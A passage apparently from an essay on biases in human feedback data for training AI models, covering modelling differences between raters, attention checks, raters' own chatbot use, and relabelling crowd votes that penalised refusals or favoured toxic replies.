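Developers can also model differences between raters. PRISM makes this easier because participants described their values and how they wanted AI to behave before they rated anything. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which features of a reply people reward. Letting the importance of some features vary between annotators improved predictions of their choices. This could stop one strict or unusually polite annotator from distorting the scores. But if everyone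 becomes stricter when training an AI, the stricter standard will become the model's baseline. To detect the change, developers would also need judgements made when no AI is learning, either from the same people or from randomly assigned groups.

Checks on effort solve a narrower problem, because they detect careless answers but not answers given out of kindness. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for instance, replaced participants who failed tests of understanding or attention in most of their experiments. Veselovsky's experiment showed that measures against chatbot use also help, but only partly.

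If developers already know the direction of a bias, they can correct the labels. Movva and colleagues found that Arena users often voted against refusals, sometimes in favour of toxic replies. They report that relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without making the model worse in general. When Meta filtered similar data with a simple safety classifier, the filtering made only a marginal difference. Relabelling also replaces the users' judgement with the developer's. That is easy to defend when a user wanted help with something dangerous, but harder when people have deliberately held an AI to a stricter standard of fairness than they apply to themselves.
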